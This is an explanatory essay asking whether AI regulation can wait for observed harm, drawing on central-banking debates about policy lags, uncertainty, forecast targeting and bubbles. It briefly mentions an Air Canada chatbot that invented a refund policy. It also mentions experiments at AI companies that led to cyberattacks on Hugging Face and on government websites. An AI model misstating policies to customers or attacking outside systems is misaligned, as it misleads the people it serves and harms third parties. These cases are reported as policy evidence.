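# Can AI Regulation Wait for Observed Harm? Policy Lags and the Lessons of Central Banking

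## What a policy lag is and why central banks argue about it

A policy lag is the time between the start of a problem and the moment policy affects it. Officials have to notice the problem, agree on a response, bring it into force, and then wait for people to change their behavior. If the problem stays the same size, the delay is mostly a nuisance. But some risks from artificial intelligence (AI) may grow during the delay. If governments regulate AI only after it has done visible damage, the harm could double while legislators are still writing the law, and the law might not catch up.

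Whether regulation can wait for observed harm depends on how the policy lag compares with the harm's doubling time, the time it takes to double. With a two-year lag, a harm that doubles every five years will be about a third larger when the policy takes effect, so a response designed for its original size will still roughly fit. A harm that doubles every six months will be sixteen times larger, and the same response will be too small.

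Economists have argued about a version of this problem since the 1940s because central banks constantly face it. A central bank, such as the Federal Reserve in the United States, manages a country's money, and one of its main jobs is to keep inflation (the rate at which prices rise) low and steady. It does this mostly by changing a short-term interest rate. A higher rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. These effects take time, so the bank changes the rate now to affect inflation a year or more from now, when the economy may look quite different.

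### One interest-rate rise, step by step

The economist Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) gave the standard breakdown of the delay: the time between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and its effects. For regulation, it helps to split the second part in two, because a law may not apply until a year or more after it passes. That makes four parts: a recognition lag (noticing the problem), a decision lag (agreeing on a response), an implementation lag (bringing it into force) and an effect lag (waiting for behaviour to change).

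The Federal Reserve's rate rise of March 2022 involved all four lags. US inflation climbed quickly above the Fed's 2 percent goal during 2021. That September, the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets the rate, signalled that it would tighten policy in the coming months. The recognition lag falls somewhere in the period before that signal, though the committee's earlier promise to keep rates low also contributed to the delay. The decision lag lasted about six months, from the signal to the first rise. The implementation lag was close to zero, because the Fed can move the rate banks pay for overnight borrowing almost at once.

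The long part of the lag comes after a rate rise. Lenders charge more for mortgages and business loans. Shares and houses tend to lose value, people who feel poorer spend less, and firms shelve investments that were only profitable at the old rate. Drawing on a selection of the main studies, Kugler (2025) estimated in *Transmission of Monetary Policy*, a speech she gave as a Fed governor, that a rate change has its maximum effect on activity and inflation after about one to two years. On that estimate, the first rise against the inflation of 2021 had its maximum effect between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2024.

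Some of the effect came before the rise itself. Between September 2021 and mid-February 2022, the interest rate on two-year US government bonds went up by nearly two percentage points because investors believed the committee's signal. Waller (2026), in *Two thoughts on the transmission of monetary policy*, estimated that this shortened the usual lag of 12 to 24 months by about six months. The signal was forward guidance, which is a public statement by a policymaker about what it will do later, or under which conditions.

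### How long the lag is

The first influential measurements came from Friedman and his co-author Anna Schwartz, who compared turning points in the growth of the US money supply with turning points in general business over 18 cycles. On average, money growth peaked about 16 months before business did and hit bottom about 12 months before. The lead varied widely from cycle to cycle, ranging from 6 to 29 months at peaks and from 4 to 22 months at troughs.

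Friedman considered the variation in the lag as much of a problem as its average length. A central bank that knew its policy took exactly 16 months to work could set it for the conditions it expected 16 months later. If the delay might be 6 months or 29, a stimulus meant for a recession can take effect during the recovery and overheat the economy. Friedman had already warned in 1948 that long and variable lags could turn well-meant policy into another random disturbance, and he therefore preferred automatic rules to officials' judgement.

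Many economists did not believe the figures. Hamburger recorded their objections in a 1971 survey, *The Lag in the Effect of Monetary Policy*. John Culbertson asked why economic swings had been so mild if stabilisation policy was that badly timed, and guessed that most of the direct effect came within three to six months. Hamburger concluded that the estimated lag depended heavily on which measure of monetary policy a researcher picked. Studies using the money supply found that national income responded fully within four or five quarters. Studies using a narrower measure, the reserves that banks hold without borrowing them from the Fed, found that less than 40 percent of the effect came within five quarters and that the full effect took two and a half years. The economist James Tobin also pressed a basic doubt about the Friedman–Schwartz method. Money may turn before business because it responds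 to business conditions, in which case the gap between the two does not measure how long policy takes to work.

Later researchers tried to isolate unexpected changes in the interest rate and track prices afterwards. Havránek and Rusnák (2012), in *Transmission Lags of Monetary Policy*, pooled 198 such estimates from 67 published studies covering 30 countries. They defined the lag as the number of months prices take to reach their lowest point after a one-percentage-point rate rise. After they corrected for what they considered flaws in some studies, the average lag was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 19. Lags were roughly 25 to 50 months in large developed economies (the United States averaged 42) and 10 to 20 months in newer members of the European Union. The best predictor of a slow response was a highly developed financial system, perhaps because it gives banks and other institutions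 more ways to protect themselves from unexpected rate changes.

The 29-month figure mixes measured low points in prices with cases where no low point had appeared yet. In about half of the estimates, prices fell and then levelled off or recovered, with an average lag of 18 months. In the other half, prices were still falling when the researchers' window closed, typically after five years. Havránek and Rusnák entered the last month of the window as the lag in those cases, which averaged 49 months. The figure is also the time to the *largest* effect, and some effect comes sooner.

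Economists still disagree about whether lags have become shorter. The main reason to think they have is that the Fed now tells traders about rate changes in advance. In Friedman's day, according to Marketplace's *Milton Friedman’s “long and variable lag,” explained*, it changed rates without any public statement and traders had to work out what it had done. Doh and Foerster (2022) found a shorter lag to inflation since 2009 in *Have Lags in Monetary Policy Transmission Shortened?*, though the estimate is very uncertain. Buda, Carvalho and colleagues used daily data in *Short and Variable Lags* and found that consumption reacted within one week, although employment kept falling for five quarters.

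Studies of prices, by contrast, find long lags. *The long and variable lags of monetary policy* (Aruoba and Drechsel) found that US consumer prices fall significantly only more than three years after a rate rise. *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests* (Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues) reviewed 409 studies and found that rate rises affect output most after about two years and prices most after four to five. It also found that researchers are more likely to report results that theory predicts, and that correcting for this cuts the estimated effects by half or more.

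Much of this disagreement comes from measuring the lag to different effects. Bond markets respond to an announcement in minutes and shoppers may respond within days, but neither response is much help in predicting when inflation will come down. The first responses very probably come sooner than they used to, but the evidence that inflation also comes down sooner is weak.

### Reacting, forecasting and fixing rules

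With a lag of a year or more, a central bank has to choose whether to respond to observed harm or to predicted harm. Under a reactive policy, the bank leaves its rate alone until published figures show inflation above target. Under a forecast-based policy, it raises its rate while inflation is still on target, because its staff expect inflation to be too high in eighteen months. Kugler concluded from long lags that policymakers should anticipate conditions as best they can. Friedman noted that accurate forecasts would make the recognition lag negative, since the bank could move before the need arose, but he thought forecasters' track record was too poor to rely on.

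The bank also has to choose how much to decide in advance. Discretion means deciding each case using the information available at the time, as the Fed's committee does when it meets. A rule is a response fixed in advance. It may be constant, like Friedman's later proposal that the money supply should grow at the same rate forever, or it may depend on a trigger, a measured condition that sets off the response. Spending on unemployment benefits, for example, rises when people lose their jobs, without anyone having to declare a recession first.

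These choices overlap. Unemployment benefit is a rule, and it is also reactive, because it pays out only after the harm has occurred. A rule can also be triggered before anyone is hurt. Several AI companies have made "if-then commitments", promising particular safeguards if their tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. Nobody needs to make a forecast when the trigger is met, although somebody had to judge earlier which ability would be dangerous.

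Rules and forward guidance also complicate the idea of a lag. Williamson (2015), in *What Do We Know About Long and Variable Lags?*, objected that counting the months from action to effect makes little sense when people look ahead. If they know what the central bank will do in each situation, they adjust before it acts, as bond investors did in late 2021. Williamson granted that this holds only to the extent that people believe the bank will do what it promised.

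### The same difficulty in AI policy

Scholars of technology study a similar problem, which David Collingridge described in a 1980 book and others now call the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling quote the central passage in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, society can still steer a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". This is worse than an ordinary lag because firms have invested by then, users depend on the product, and both will resist change. A central bank would face a comparable problem if changing the interest rate had less effect the longer it waited.

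Collingridge thought some control was still possible and proposed remedies, including keeping several technical options open, limiting how deeply a technology becomes entrenched, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Most of these reduce the disadvantages of acting late. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma and skip the remedies.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is real but has seldom prevented effective regulation. For example, industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cut their emissions afterwards. The article adds that this pattern counts as success only where the damage does not arrive suddenly or become irreversible in the meantime. It also lists the kinds of risk that have been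 hardest to manage, including diffuse and weakly defined technological capabilities, which is a fair description of AI systems that can do many different tasks.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies a related term, the "pacing problem", to AI. The term refers to the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change, so it concerns the decision and implementation lags. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives an example. Some rules decide which AI models need extra care by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not capture.

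The literature on AI policy calls the recognition lag the "evidence dilemma." According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), measures taken early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. The 2026 edition added that early action can entrench measures that do not work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes the dilemma at length and proposes ways to produce evidence sooner, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and reporting of adverse events. These proposals shorten the recognition lag but not the other three parts of the policy lag.

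### Where the comparison is weak

A central bank has one main instrument, its policy interest rate, and economists have estimated the effect of a one-percentage-point change in it hundreds of times. AI policy has many instruments, including disclosure duties, safety tests, liability and limits on access. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, so nobody can say how much regulation would offset a given rise in risk.

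The Fed also gets new inflation figures every month, broken down by type of good and service. Measures of AI systems' capabilities and effects are immature by comparison. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, incident reporting is patchy, and developers keep much of the relevant information to themselves. AI regulation also has no counterpart to the Fed's 2 percent inflation goal. Companies often set acceptable levels of risk implicitly through their own policies, and there is no established mechanism for checking those decisions before a release.

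These gaps limit what AI policymakers can borrow from central banking. The reasoning about timing carries over, because it requires only that the problem change while policymakers wait, but the estimated lag lengths do not. Central bankers with decades of monthly data still disagree over whether prices respond most strongly after one year or after four, so any claim to know the effect lag of an AI law to within a few months deserves some skepticism.

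Mistakes are also easier to undo in monetary policy. A committee that raised its rate too far can lower it at the next meeting, although the error will have done some harm to the economy. A developer that publishes the weights of an AI model, the learned numbers that make it run, cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

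## The case for waiting until harms are observed

Some rules, like published model weights, are hard to take back. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who blogs as prof serious warns that engineers build systems around a regulation, and that rebuilding those systems may be much harder than changing the regulation. Restrictions can also stop the experiments that would show whether they are needed, leaving the uncertainty that justified them unresolved.

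Most people who want AI regulation to wait for observed harm accept that AI may be harmful, but they think officials who act early know too little about the problem and their own policy tools to expect to do more good than damage. Central bankers have worked out both parts of this argument in some detail.

### Using an uncertain instrument less

The part about instruments comes from Brainard (1967), *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Economists already knew that uncertainty about outside shocks alone does not change the best policy. Brainard asked what happens when the policymaker does not know how strong the instrument is.

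Batini, Martin and Salmon (1999), in *Monetary policy and uncertainty*, explain the answer with a small model. A central bank wants to minimize the expected squared distance between inflation and its target. That quantity is the square of the average miss plus the variance of inflation. A larger rate rise reduces the average miss, but it also adds variance, because the bank is multiplying a bigger number by an effect it does not know. The best compromise is:

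response = average effect ÷ (average effect² + variance of the effect) × gap

The gap is how far inflation will be above target if the bank does nothing. Suppose it is 2 percentage points, and a one-point rate rise lowers inflation by half a point on average. A bank certain of that effect would raise its rate by 4 points. Now suppose the effect has a standard deviation of half a point, which makes its variance 0.25. The formula gives 0.5 ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) × 2, or a rise of 2 points. The bank raises its rate by half as much and expects inflation to stay one point above target.

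The 2-point rise has the smallest expected squared miss of the three options, though it looks timid. Doing nothing gives 4. The full 4-point rise also gives 4, because its average miss is zero but its variance is 4. The 2-point rise gives 2, with 1 from the squared average miss and 1 from the variance. With this much uncertainty, the full response is no better than inaction, and with any more it would be worse.

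How far to hold back depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the average effect. If the standard deviation is twice the average, the best response is a fifth of the full one. Economists have found the same pattern in models fitted to real data, including the five-equation model of the British economy in *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules* (1999). AI regulators know far less about the strength of their instruments than the Bank of England does, so by Brainard's reasoning they should use them sparingly.

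But the formula determines how much to do and does not favor delay. The gap in the formula is itself a prediction. A bank that follows it acts immediately by a small amount, then acts again when it sees how much of the problem remains. To justify waiting, one must also assume that the uncertainty will shrink with time and that the problem will not grow much in the meantime.

The result also has exceptions, as Brainard knew. In *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy*, Jerome Powell (2018), then chair of the Federal Reserve, compared it to starting with a small dose of an unfamiliar medicine, but he named two cases where doing too little is worse than doing too much. The first is when a disaster such as a financial crisis threatens. The second is when people start to doubt that inflation will come back down, because a weak response can deepen the doubt. Batini and colleagues add that a policymaker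 who is unsure of the whole model and wants to limit the worst outcome may need to act more aggressively, for instance if shocks might last longer than expected. Caution therefore seems right for AI harms like bad customer advice, but much less clearly right for catastrophic ones.

### Acting on what officials can see

The other part of the argument concerns knowledge of the problem. The economist Athanasios Orphanides examined the figures available to US policymakers in the 1970s. Policymakers relied on estimates of spare capacity, or how much more the economy could produce without pushing up inflation. One such estimate is the natural rate of unemployment, the level below which inflation tends to rise.

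Orphanides and John Williams found that the Fed's estimates of the natural rate of unemployment were badly wrong. According to Powell, from 1965 to the early 1980s officials put the rate well below where economists now put it, so unemployment looked too high to them and they were wary of raising it further. In hindsight, the labor market was tight for most of that period and added to inflation, which reached double digits. Powell concluded that the Fed had put too much weight on an imprecise estimate and too little on evidence that people expected higher inflation.

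This supports reacting to measured inflation rather than estimated slack. But the Fed's error was doing too little about visible inflation, so this does not show that it acted too early.

A better example of successful waiting comes from 1996, when unemployment was below the estimated natural rate and many on the Fed's committee wanted to raise interest rates before inflation appeared. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, suspected that rising productivity had changed the economy, and he persuaded them to wait one more meeting for clearer signs. The committee raised the rate only once between mid-1996 and late 1998, and inflation fell. Powell told this story while defending the gradual rate rises of 2015 to 2018. He thought waiting had been fairly safe because the public by the 1990s trusted the Fed to control inflation, so a small rise in inflation was less likely to feed on itself.

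Supporters of waiting tell stories of early worries about technology that proved wrong. In Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), an interview, the regulation scholar Bronwyn Howell recalls the man who had to walk in front of early cars with a flag. Lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, but a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for fast cars once it was gone. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser write in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, February 2026) that authorities worried steam train passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour and neglected exploding boilers. People retell these stories because the early worry was wrong, so the stories can't show how often early worries are right.

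Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser do not recommend waiting either, and compare it to letting pollution run its course before cleaning it up. They argue that legislators do not have to choose between acting badly now and acting too late, because they can change a law after passing it. They want tentative tools and regulators who keep revising them, which is close to what Brainard's formula implies. They admit that this is difficult because agreement on a rule is hard to reach, so institutions tend to leave the rule alone afterwards.

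### Lean or clean

Central bankers have long argued about whether to wait before responding to asset bubbles, in which the prices of shares or houses rise far above what they are plausibly worth. A central bank can "lean" against a bubble by raising interest rates while prices climb, or "clean" up after the crash by cutting them.

In a 2002 speech, after the crash in technology shares, Greenspan argued for cleaning up after a bubble bursts because nobody can be sure it exists until then. He said a small rate rise would not deter investors who expect huge gains, and one big enough to deter them would damage the whole economy. The recession of 2001 was mild, which he later took as evidence that cleaning up had worked.

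William White and Claudio Borio, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had warned against this view for years before the 2008 financial crisis. White argued again in 2009 that when people have bought overpriced assets with borrowed money, a crash leaves households and banks struggling with debt, and lower interest rates do little to make them spend. Each clean-up with low interest rates also encourages the next round of borrowing, so the crashes get bigger. Borio and Philip Lowe answered the point about identifying bubbles by showing that unusually fast credit growth together with unusually high asset prices gave useful warning of banking crises, even though neither proves that a bubble exists.

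The crisis weakened Greenspan's position but did not settle the debate. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, later calculated that raising interest rates to restrain financial booms loses more jobs than it saves by making crises rarer or milder. But few people now argue that cleaning up after a crash is enough. Powell noted that before the last two recessions, dangerous excesses had appeared mainly in financial markets rather than in inflation, so a central bank watching only inflation would have missed them.

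The crashes of 2000 and 2008 differed mostly in how much debt was involved. Cutting interest rates afterwards worked tolerably well in 2000, when the losses fell on shareholders, but badly in 2008, when they disabled the banks that were supposed to pass the cuts on to borrowers. An AI regulator who plans to respond after harm occurs has to ask whether the courts, hospitals or computer networks needed for the response would still be working.

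### Slow diffusion and resilience

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known argument in AI policy for holding back on drastic measures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI methods, the products that use them, and people's adoption of those products each advance at a different speed. Because adoption is slow, they expect the large effects on the economy to take decades. They think policymakers should use that time to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Drastic measures against an imagined superintelligence, they argue, would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal.

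In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that slow adoption supports their view of the labor market. They were correcting a common misreading that slow adoption is their whole argument, including for safety. A criminal who wants to use AI for an attack does not have to wait for any organization to adopt it, so their argument about misuse relies on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society has prepared.

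Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is computer security. After the first internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, issued patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Nobody restricted access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited greatly from them. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with the US government's attempt to restrict software for encryption, which now protects online banking. The government gave up that attempt after losing in court and changing its policy.

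Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restrictions on AI would hold. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that widely available models trail the most capable ones by a few months at most. If a restriction would delay attackers by only months, they would rather work on defenses that hold whichever model an attacker uses, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA. RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* adds that if AI accidents keep happening, countries that handle them well could overtake those that built the technology first.

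Kapoor and Narayanan would wait before restricting AI companies, but they would build defenses now. Governments have been slow to do so. Narayanan's slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology* describe preparation for catastrophic risks as "on track", but the 2026 essay is more pessimistic. It calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming and accepts that many schools, hospitals and power grids will be in real danger. If governments postpone restrictions in favor of resilience but fail to build it, the public will have neither form of protection.

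Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more explicit about what would change their minds. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. In November they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organization that will test for this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that in their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with better models. They still expect human institutions to limit how fast society changes, but they are no longer simply waiting, because they regularly measure whether their main assumption is failing.

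### Whether existing law already responds

Existing laws still apply to AI while legislators wait to write new ones. Chisholm (2026), in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, points out that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and that laws on negligence, discrimination and price-fixing also apply. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. Companies that expect to pay for harm have a reason to prevent it. Chisholm also expects thousands of judges deciding real disputes to learn more than one legislature imagining hypothetical ones.

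Chisholm allows for rules before anyone is hurt, if lawmakers name the danger, show why current law is inadequate and fit the remedy to that danger. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel wanted a similar burden of proof and complained that AI proposals followed the order "Ready! Fire! Aim!"

Some governments also reason this way. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sees no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argues that Britain lacks the energy and data centers to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there. These barriers to domestic development do nothing about systems that companies build elsewhere and British people use.

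Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) give the main reply to Chisholm in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They argue that governments build up regulatory debt when they stretch laws written for other industries to cover new technology, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when they take shortcuts that make every later change harder. Liability also has a more basic limit. It deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay, and only if the victim can show who caused the harm. This deterrent is adequate for a misleading chatbot but very weak for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer many times over.

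### Reacting faster

Defenders of waiting can accept much of this criticism and still argue that the problem is slow reaction. A harm that doubles every six months would grow sixteenfold during a two-year policy lag, but only twofold during a six-month lag.

Prof serious proposes an observatory with access to data on how people use AI, reports of incidents and near misses, and enough technical staff to interpret them. It would communicate directly with bodies that can order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. A legislature could grant these powers in advance, to be used only once there is evidence of harm, which would remove most of the decision lag.

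The observatory would need a consistent way to count harms. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, Esmer and Ozel (2026) call for a standardized, independently verified system for tracking them. Howell cited a tally of 123 harmful AI incidents in 2023 and concluded that harm was vanishingly rare given how many people used the technology. But such a tally depends on what people report. If it doubled, nobody could tell whether harm had doubled or reporting had improved. A central bank could not set policy using an inflation figure with the same defect.

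The strongest version of the case for waiting adds faster reporting and lets regulators act on evidence from tests and near misses before people suffer harm. Most of these measures would be worth adopting whatever else governments decide. However, a regulator who acts on a failed test is acting on a warning, so this version is no longer strictly reactive. Faster reporting also does not shorten the effect lag, the time a policy takes to work once it is adopted.

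### What waiting has to assume

Even a quick response depends on someone noticing the harm while it is still small, and events in the summer of 2026 give reason to doubt that someone will. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments at AI companies that led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released the models involved, so customer complaints and data on public use would have given no warning. The attacks had outside victims and did come to light, so policymakers who wait for observed harm can now respond. But if a dangerous experiment stays inside a company, there may be no one to report it.

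For waiting to work, the harm also has to grow slowly compared with the response. In the worked example, the bank removed half of the expected gap. If the gap more than doubled before each new decision, a bank that kept removing half would fall further behind, even with no delay in its information. Delay makes this worse, because the critical lag (the longest delay at which a reaction still works) gets shorter as growth gets faster. Slow adoption limits the growth of harms that spread through workplaces, but Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it gives no such protection against attackers.

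Finally, waiting works only if someone can repair the damage. Air Canada could pay its passenger back. A company that used a biased hiring system can compensate the applicants it turned away, if they find out about the bias. But nobody can compensate the people who die in an epidemic, and checks on DNA orders help only if they are in place before an attacker orders the DNA.

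## The case for acting on forecasts

If an interest-rate change takes two years to affect prices, a central bank cannot change today's inflation, which earlier decisions have largely determined. It can only influence later inflation, so a bank that raises its rate because inflation is high now is assuming that inflation will still be high in two years. That assumption is itself a forecast, and supporters of forecast-based policy think a bank can usually improve on it by looking at other evidence.

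### Aiming two years ahead

Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, turned this idea into a procedure. New Zealand, Canada, Britain, Sweden and a few other countries had recently given their central banks inflation targets, typically 2 percent, and some doubted that a bank could hit a target with an instrument that works so slowly. Svensson proposed that the bank set policy so that its own inflation forecast meets the target.

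His model of the economy has two main equations:

next year's inflation = this year's inflation + a × output gap

next year's output gap = b × this year's output gap − c × real interest rate

The output gap is how far the economy is running above its normal capacity, and the real interest rate is the bank's rate minus inflation. A higher rate lowers output after one year, and lower output reduces inflation a year after that. (The full model adds random shocks and an outside influence on the economy.)

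The bank forecasts inflation two years ahead, because its interest rate can't affect inflation any sooner. It then sets the rate that makes the forecast equal its target. A year later it repeats this with new data.

Suppose that a, b and c are all one half, inflation is on its 2 percent target, and output is 1 percent above capacity. If the bank leaves its rate at 2 percent, inflation will be 2.5 percent next year and 2.75 percent the year after. It is too late to change next year's inflation. To bring inflation the year after down to 2 percent, the bank has to raise its rate to 5 percent now, while inflation is still on target. The table compares this bank with one that waits until inflation is above target before following the procedure.

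| Year | Acts at once: inflation | Rate | Output gap | Waits a year: inflation | Rate | Output gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The bank that waits gets higher inflation, a higher peak interest rate and a deeper slump. The bank that acts at once cuts its rate in year 1 even though inflation is above target. This is correct because its earlier rate rise has already slowed the economy enough to bring inflation down. A bank watching only current inflation would have raised the rate again. The swings are this large partly because the bank targets only inflation. Svensson shows that a bank that also wants steady output should bring its forecast back to target gradually.

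The procedure also makes the bank easier to judge. Inflation two years from now will depend partly on shocks nobody can foresee, so a missed target does not prove the bank made a bad decision. But outsiders can examine the forecast immediately. Woodford's *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy* names the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand as the clearest examples of this approach. These banks justify their decisions in large part by discussing their projections publicly.

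Long lags make forecasting harder as well as more necessary, which is the obvious objection to acting on forecasts. In *How Feasible Is a Flexible Monetary Policy?*, Cagan and Schwartz (1987) argued that longer lags make it less practical to steer the economy over short periods. They calculated how fast the money supply would have to grow to reach a spending goal within a few quarters. Because each change keeps affecting spending for many quarters, the required path was complicated, and small errors could cause the instability that Friedman had warned about.

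This is a good objection, but it does not favor waiting for observed inflation. A bank that reacts late faces the same lag and unforeseen shocks, and has less information about what is coming. Friedman's constant money growth rule ignored current inflation as well as forecasts.

### Raising rates before inflation rose

The standard example of acting early is the Federal Reserve's decision in February 1994 to raise its rate to 3.25 percent even though inflation had been falling. The Fed had kept the rate at 3 percent since September 1992 while households, firms and banks recovered from heavy debts. According to Kliesen (2023), in *Risk Management in Monetary Policymaking*, inflation fell from 3.25 percent in February 1993 to 2.5 percent in January 1994.

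Greenspan explained the decision to Congress later that month, in testimony that appears in the Federal Reserve's *1994 Monetary Policy Objectives* (1994). He called the rate rise "low-cost insurance". If policy was too loose, he said, the effect might not appear in price figures for a year or more, so a Fed that waited for inflation to worsen "would have waited far too long". By then small rate rises would no longer be enough, and larger ones would hurt the economy. He relied instead on evidence that the real interest rate was about zero, spare capacity was shrinking, and borrowers' finances had improved enough for them to spend again.

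The drawbacks of acting early grew as the Fed kept raising rates. Within a year it had doubled its rate to 6 percent, including a rise of 0.75 points in November 1994. It did not raise rates by that much again until 2022. The rises surprised investors, and Greenspan put that year's paper losses on bonds and shares at $750 billion. After the fourth rise, Democrats criticized him because they feared that higher rates would end the expansion, according to Deseret News' *Greenspan Defends Increase in Rates*.

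The expansion continued, and unemployment fell from 6.6 to 5.4 percent during the year of rate rises. Inflation stayed around 3 percent before slowing to 1.9 percent in 1997. Kliesen calls the episode "a roaring success" because expectations of inflation came down without a recession.

The Fed's 1994 tightening is weaker evidence for forecasting than its reputation suggests. Inflation kept coming in lower than Greenspan and his colleagues expected. Kliesen found that Fed staff forecasts made two meetings ahead overpredicted it by an average of 0.4 percentage points, though he could check only five quarters. He also compared the Fed's decisions with the Taylor rule, a formula that sets the interest rate from current inflation and the output gap. With the data available at the time, the formula gave a rise from 3.8 to 4.8 percent, much smaller than the Fed's rise from 3 to 6. Without knowing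 what inflation would have been at lower rates, we can't tell whether it stayed low because of the extra tightening or because productivity was growing unusually fast, as Greenspan began to suspect in March 1994.

The Fed could risk some error because it was willing to reverse course. When the economy slowed in 1995, it cut its interest rate three times between July and the following January, by a total of 0.75 percentage points, although inflation excluding food and energy was still about 3 percent.

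### How far ahead to look

Forecasts become harder to use when people know that policy depends on them. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, considered a central bank that tries to keep private forecasters' inflation predictions exactly at its 2 percent target. If it succeeded, forecasters would expect it to offset every shock and would always predict 2 percent, so their predictions would contain no information about the shocks the bank was supposed to offset. Bernanke and Woodford showed that such strict targeting typically has no self-consistent outcome. They concluded that a central bank needs its own explicit model of the economy, as in Svensson's procedure.

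A bank with its own model can still look too far ahead. Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules in five models of the US economy in which people know the bank's rule and plan accordingly. Under some rules, inflation could follow many different paths and nothing in the economy determined which one it took, which economists call indeterminacy. As a rough example, suppose a bank responds only to the inflation it expects in four years, and people start to expect a burst of inflation that will fade before then. The bank's four-year forecast does not change, so it does nothing, and the burst can happen just because people expected it.

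Nearly every version of the rule with a four-year horizon and no response to current output had this defect in four of the five models, all except the one in which inflation changes very slowly. Levin and colleagues also checked ten rules from earlier research. All five that used forecasts at least two years ahead failed in two or more models. Rules that used a one-year-ahead forecast and responded moderately to both the forecast and the current output gap gave a single outcome in every model.

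The best horizon for the inflation forecast was never longer than a year, and even then forecasting helped only a little. A rule performed better the less inflation and output varied under it. By this measure, forecast-based rules performed at most 20 percent better than the best rules that used only current figures, and no more than 5 percent better in three of the models.

This result weakens the case for elaborate forecasting but gives little support to waiting for harm. The rules that used current figures responded to the output gap, and an economy running above capacity is an early sign of inflation. The models also had fairly short lags, with inflation responding most after three to nine quarters. Levin and colleagues cite other estimates that put the lag at about three years. They also tested only fixed formulas for the interest rate and left procedures like Svensson's to later research.

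Indeterminacy applies only partly to AI. An AI model does not become able to design a virus because people expect it to, but developers do respond to regulation they expect. If a government promised to restrict training whenever the five-year outlook became bad enough, companies might rush to train their models first, which would worsen the outlook. Companies also have some of the best information about what their systems will soon be able to do, but they have a reason to predict slow progress if predicting fast progress would bring restrictions. A regulator therefore needs its own staff and data for forecasting, much as a central bank, in Bernanke and Woodford's analysis, needs its own model.

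The results on forecast horizons suggest forecasting no further ahead than the policy lag requires. A law that takes three years to pass and apply still requires a three-year forecast. Giving an agency powers in advance would shorten both the lag and the forecast needed.

### Why AI policy might need a head start

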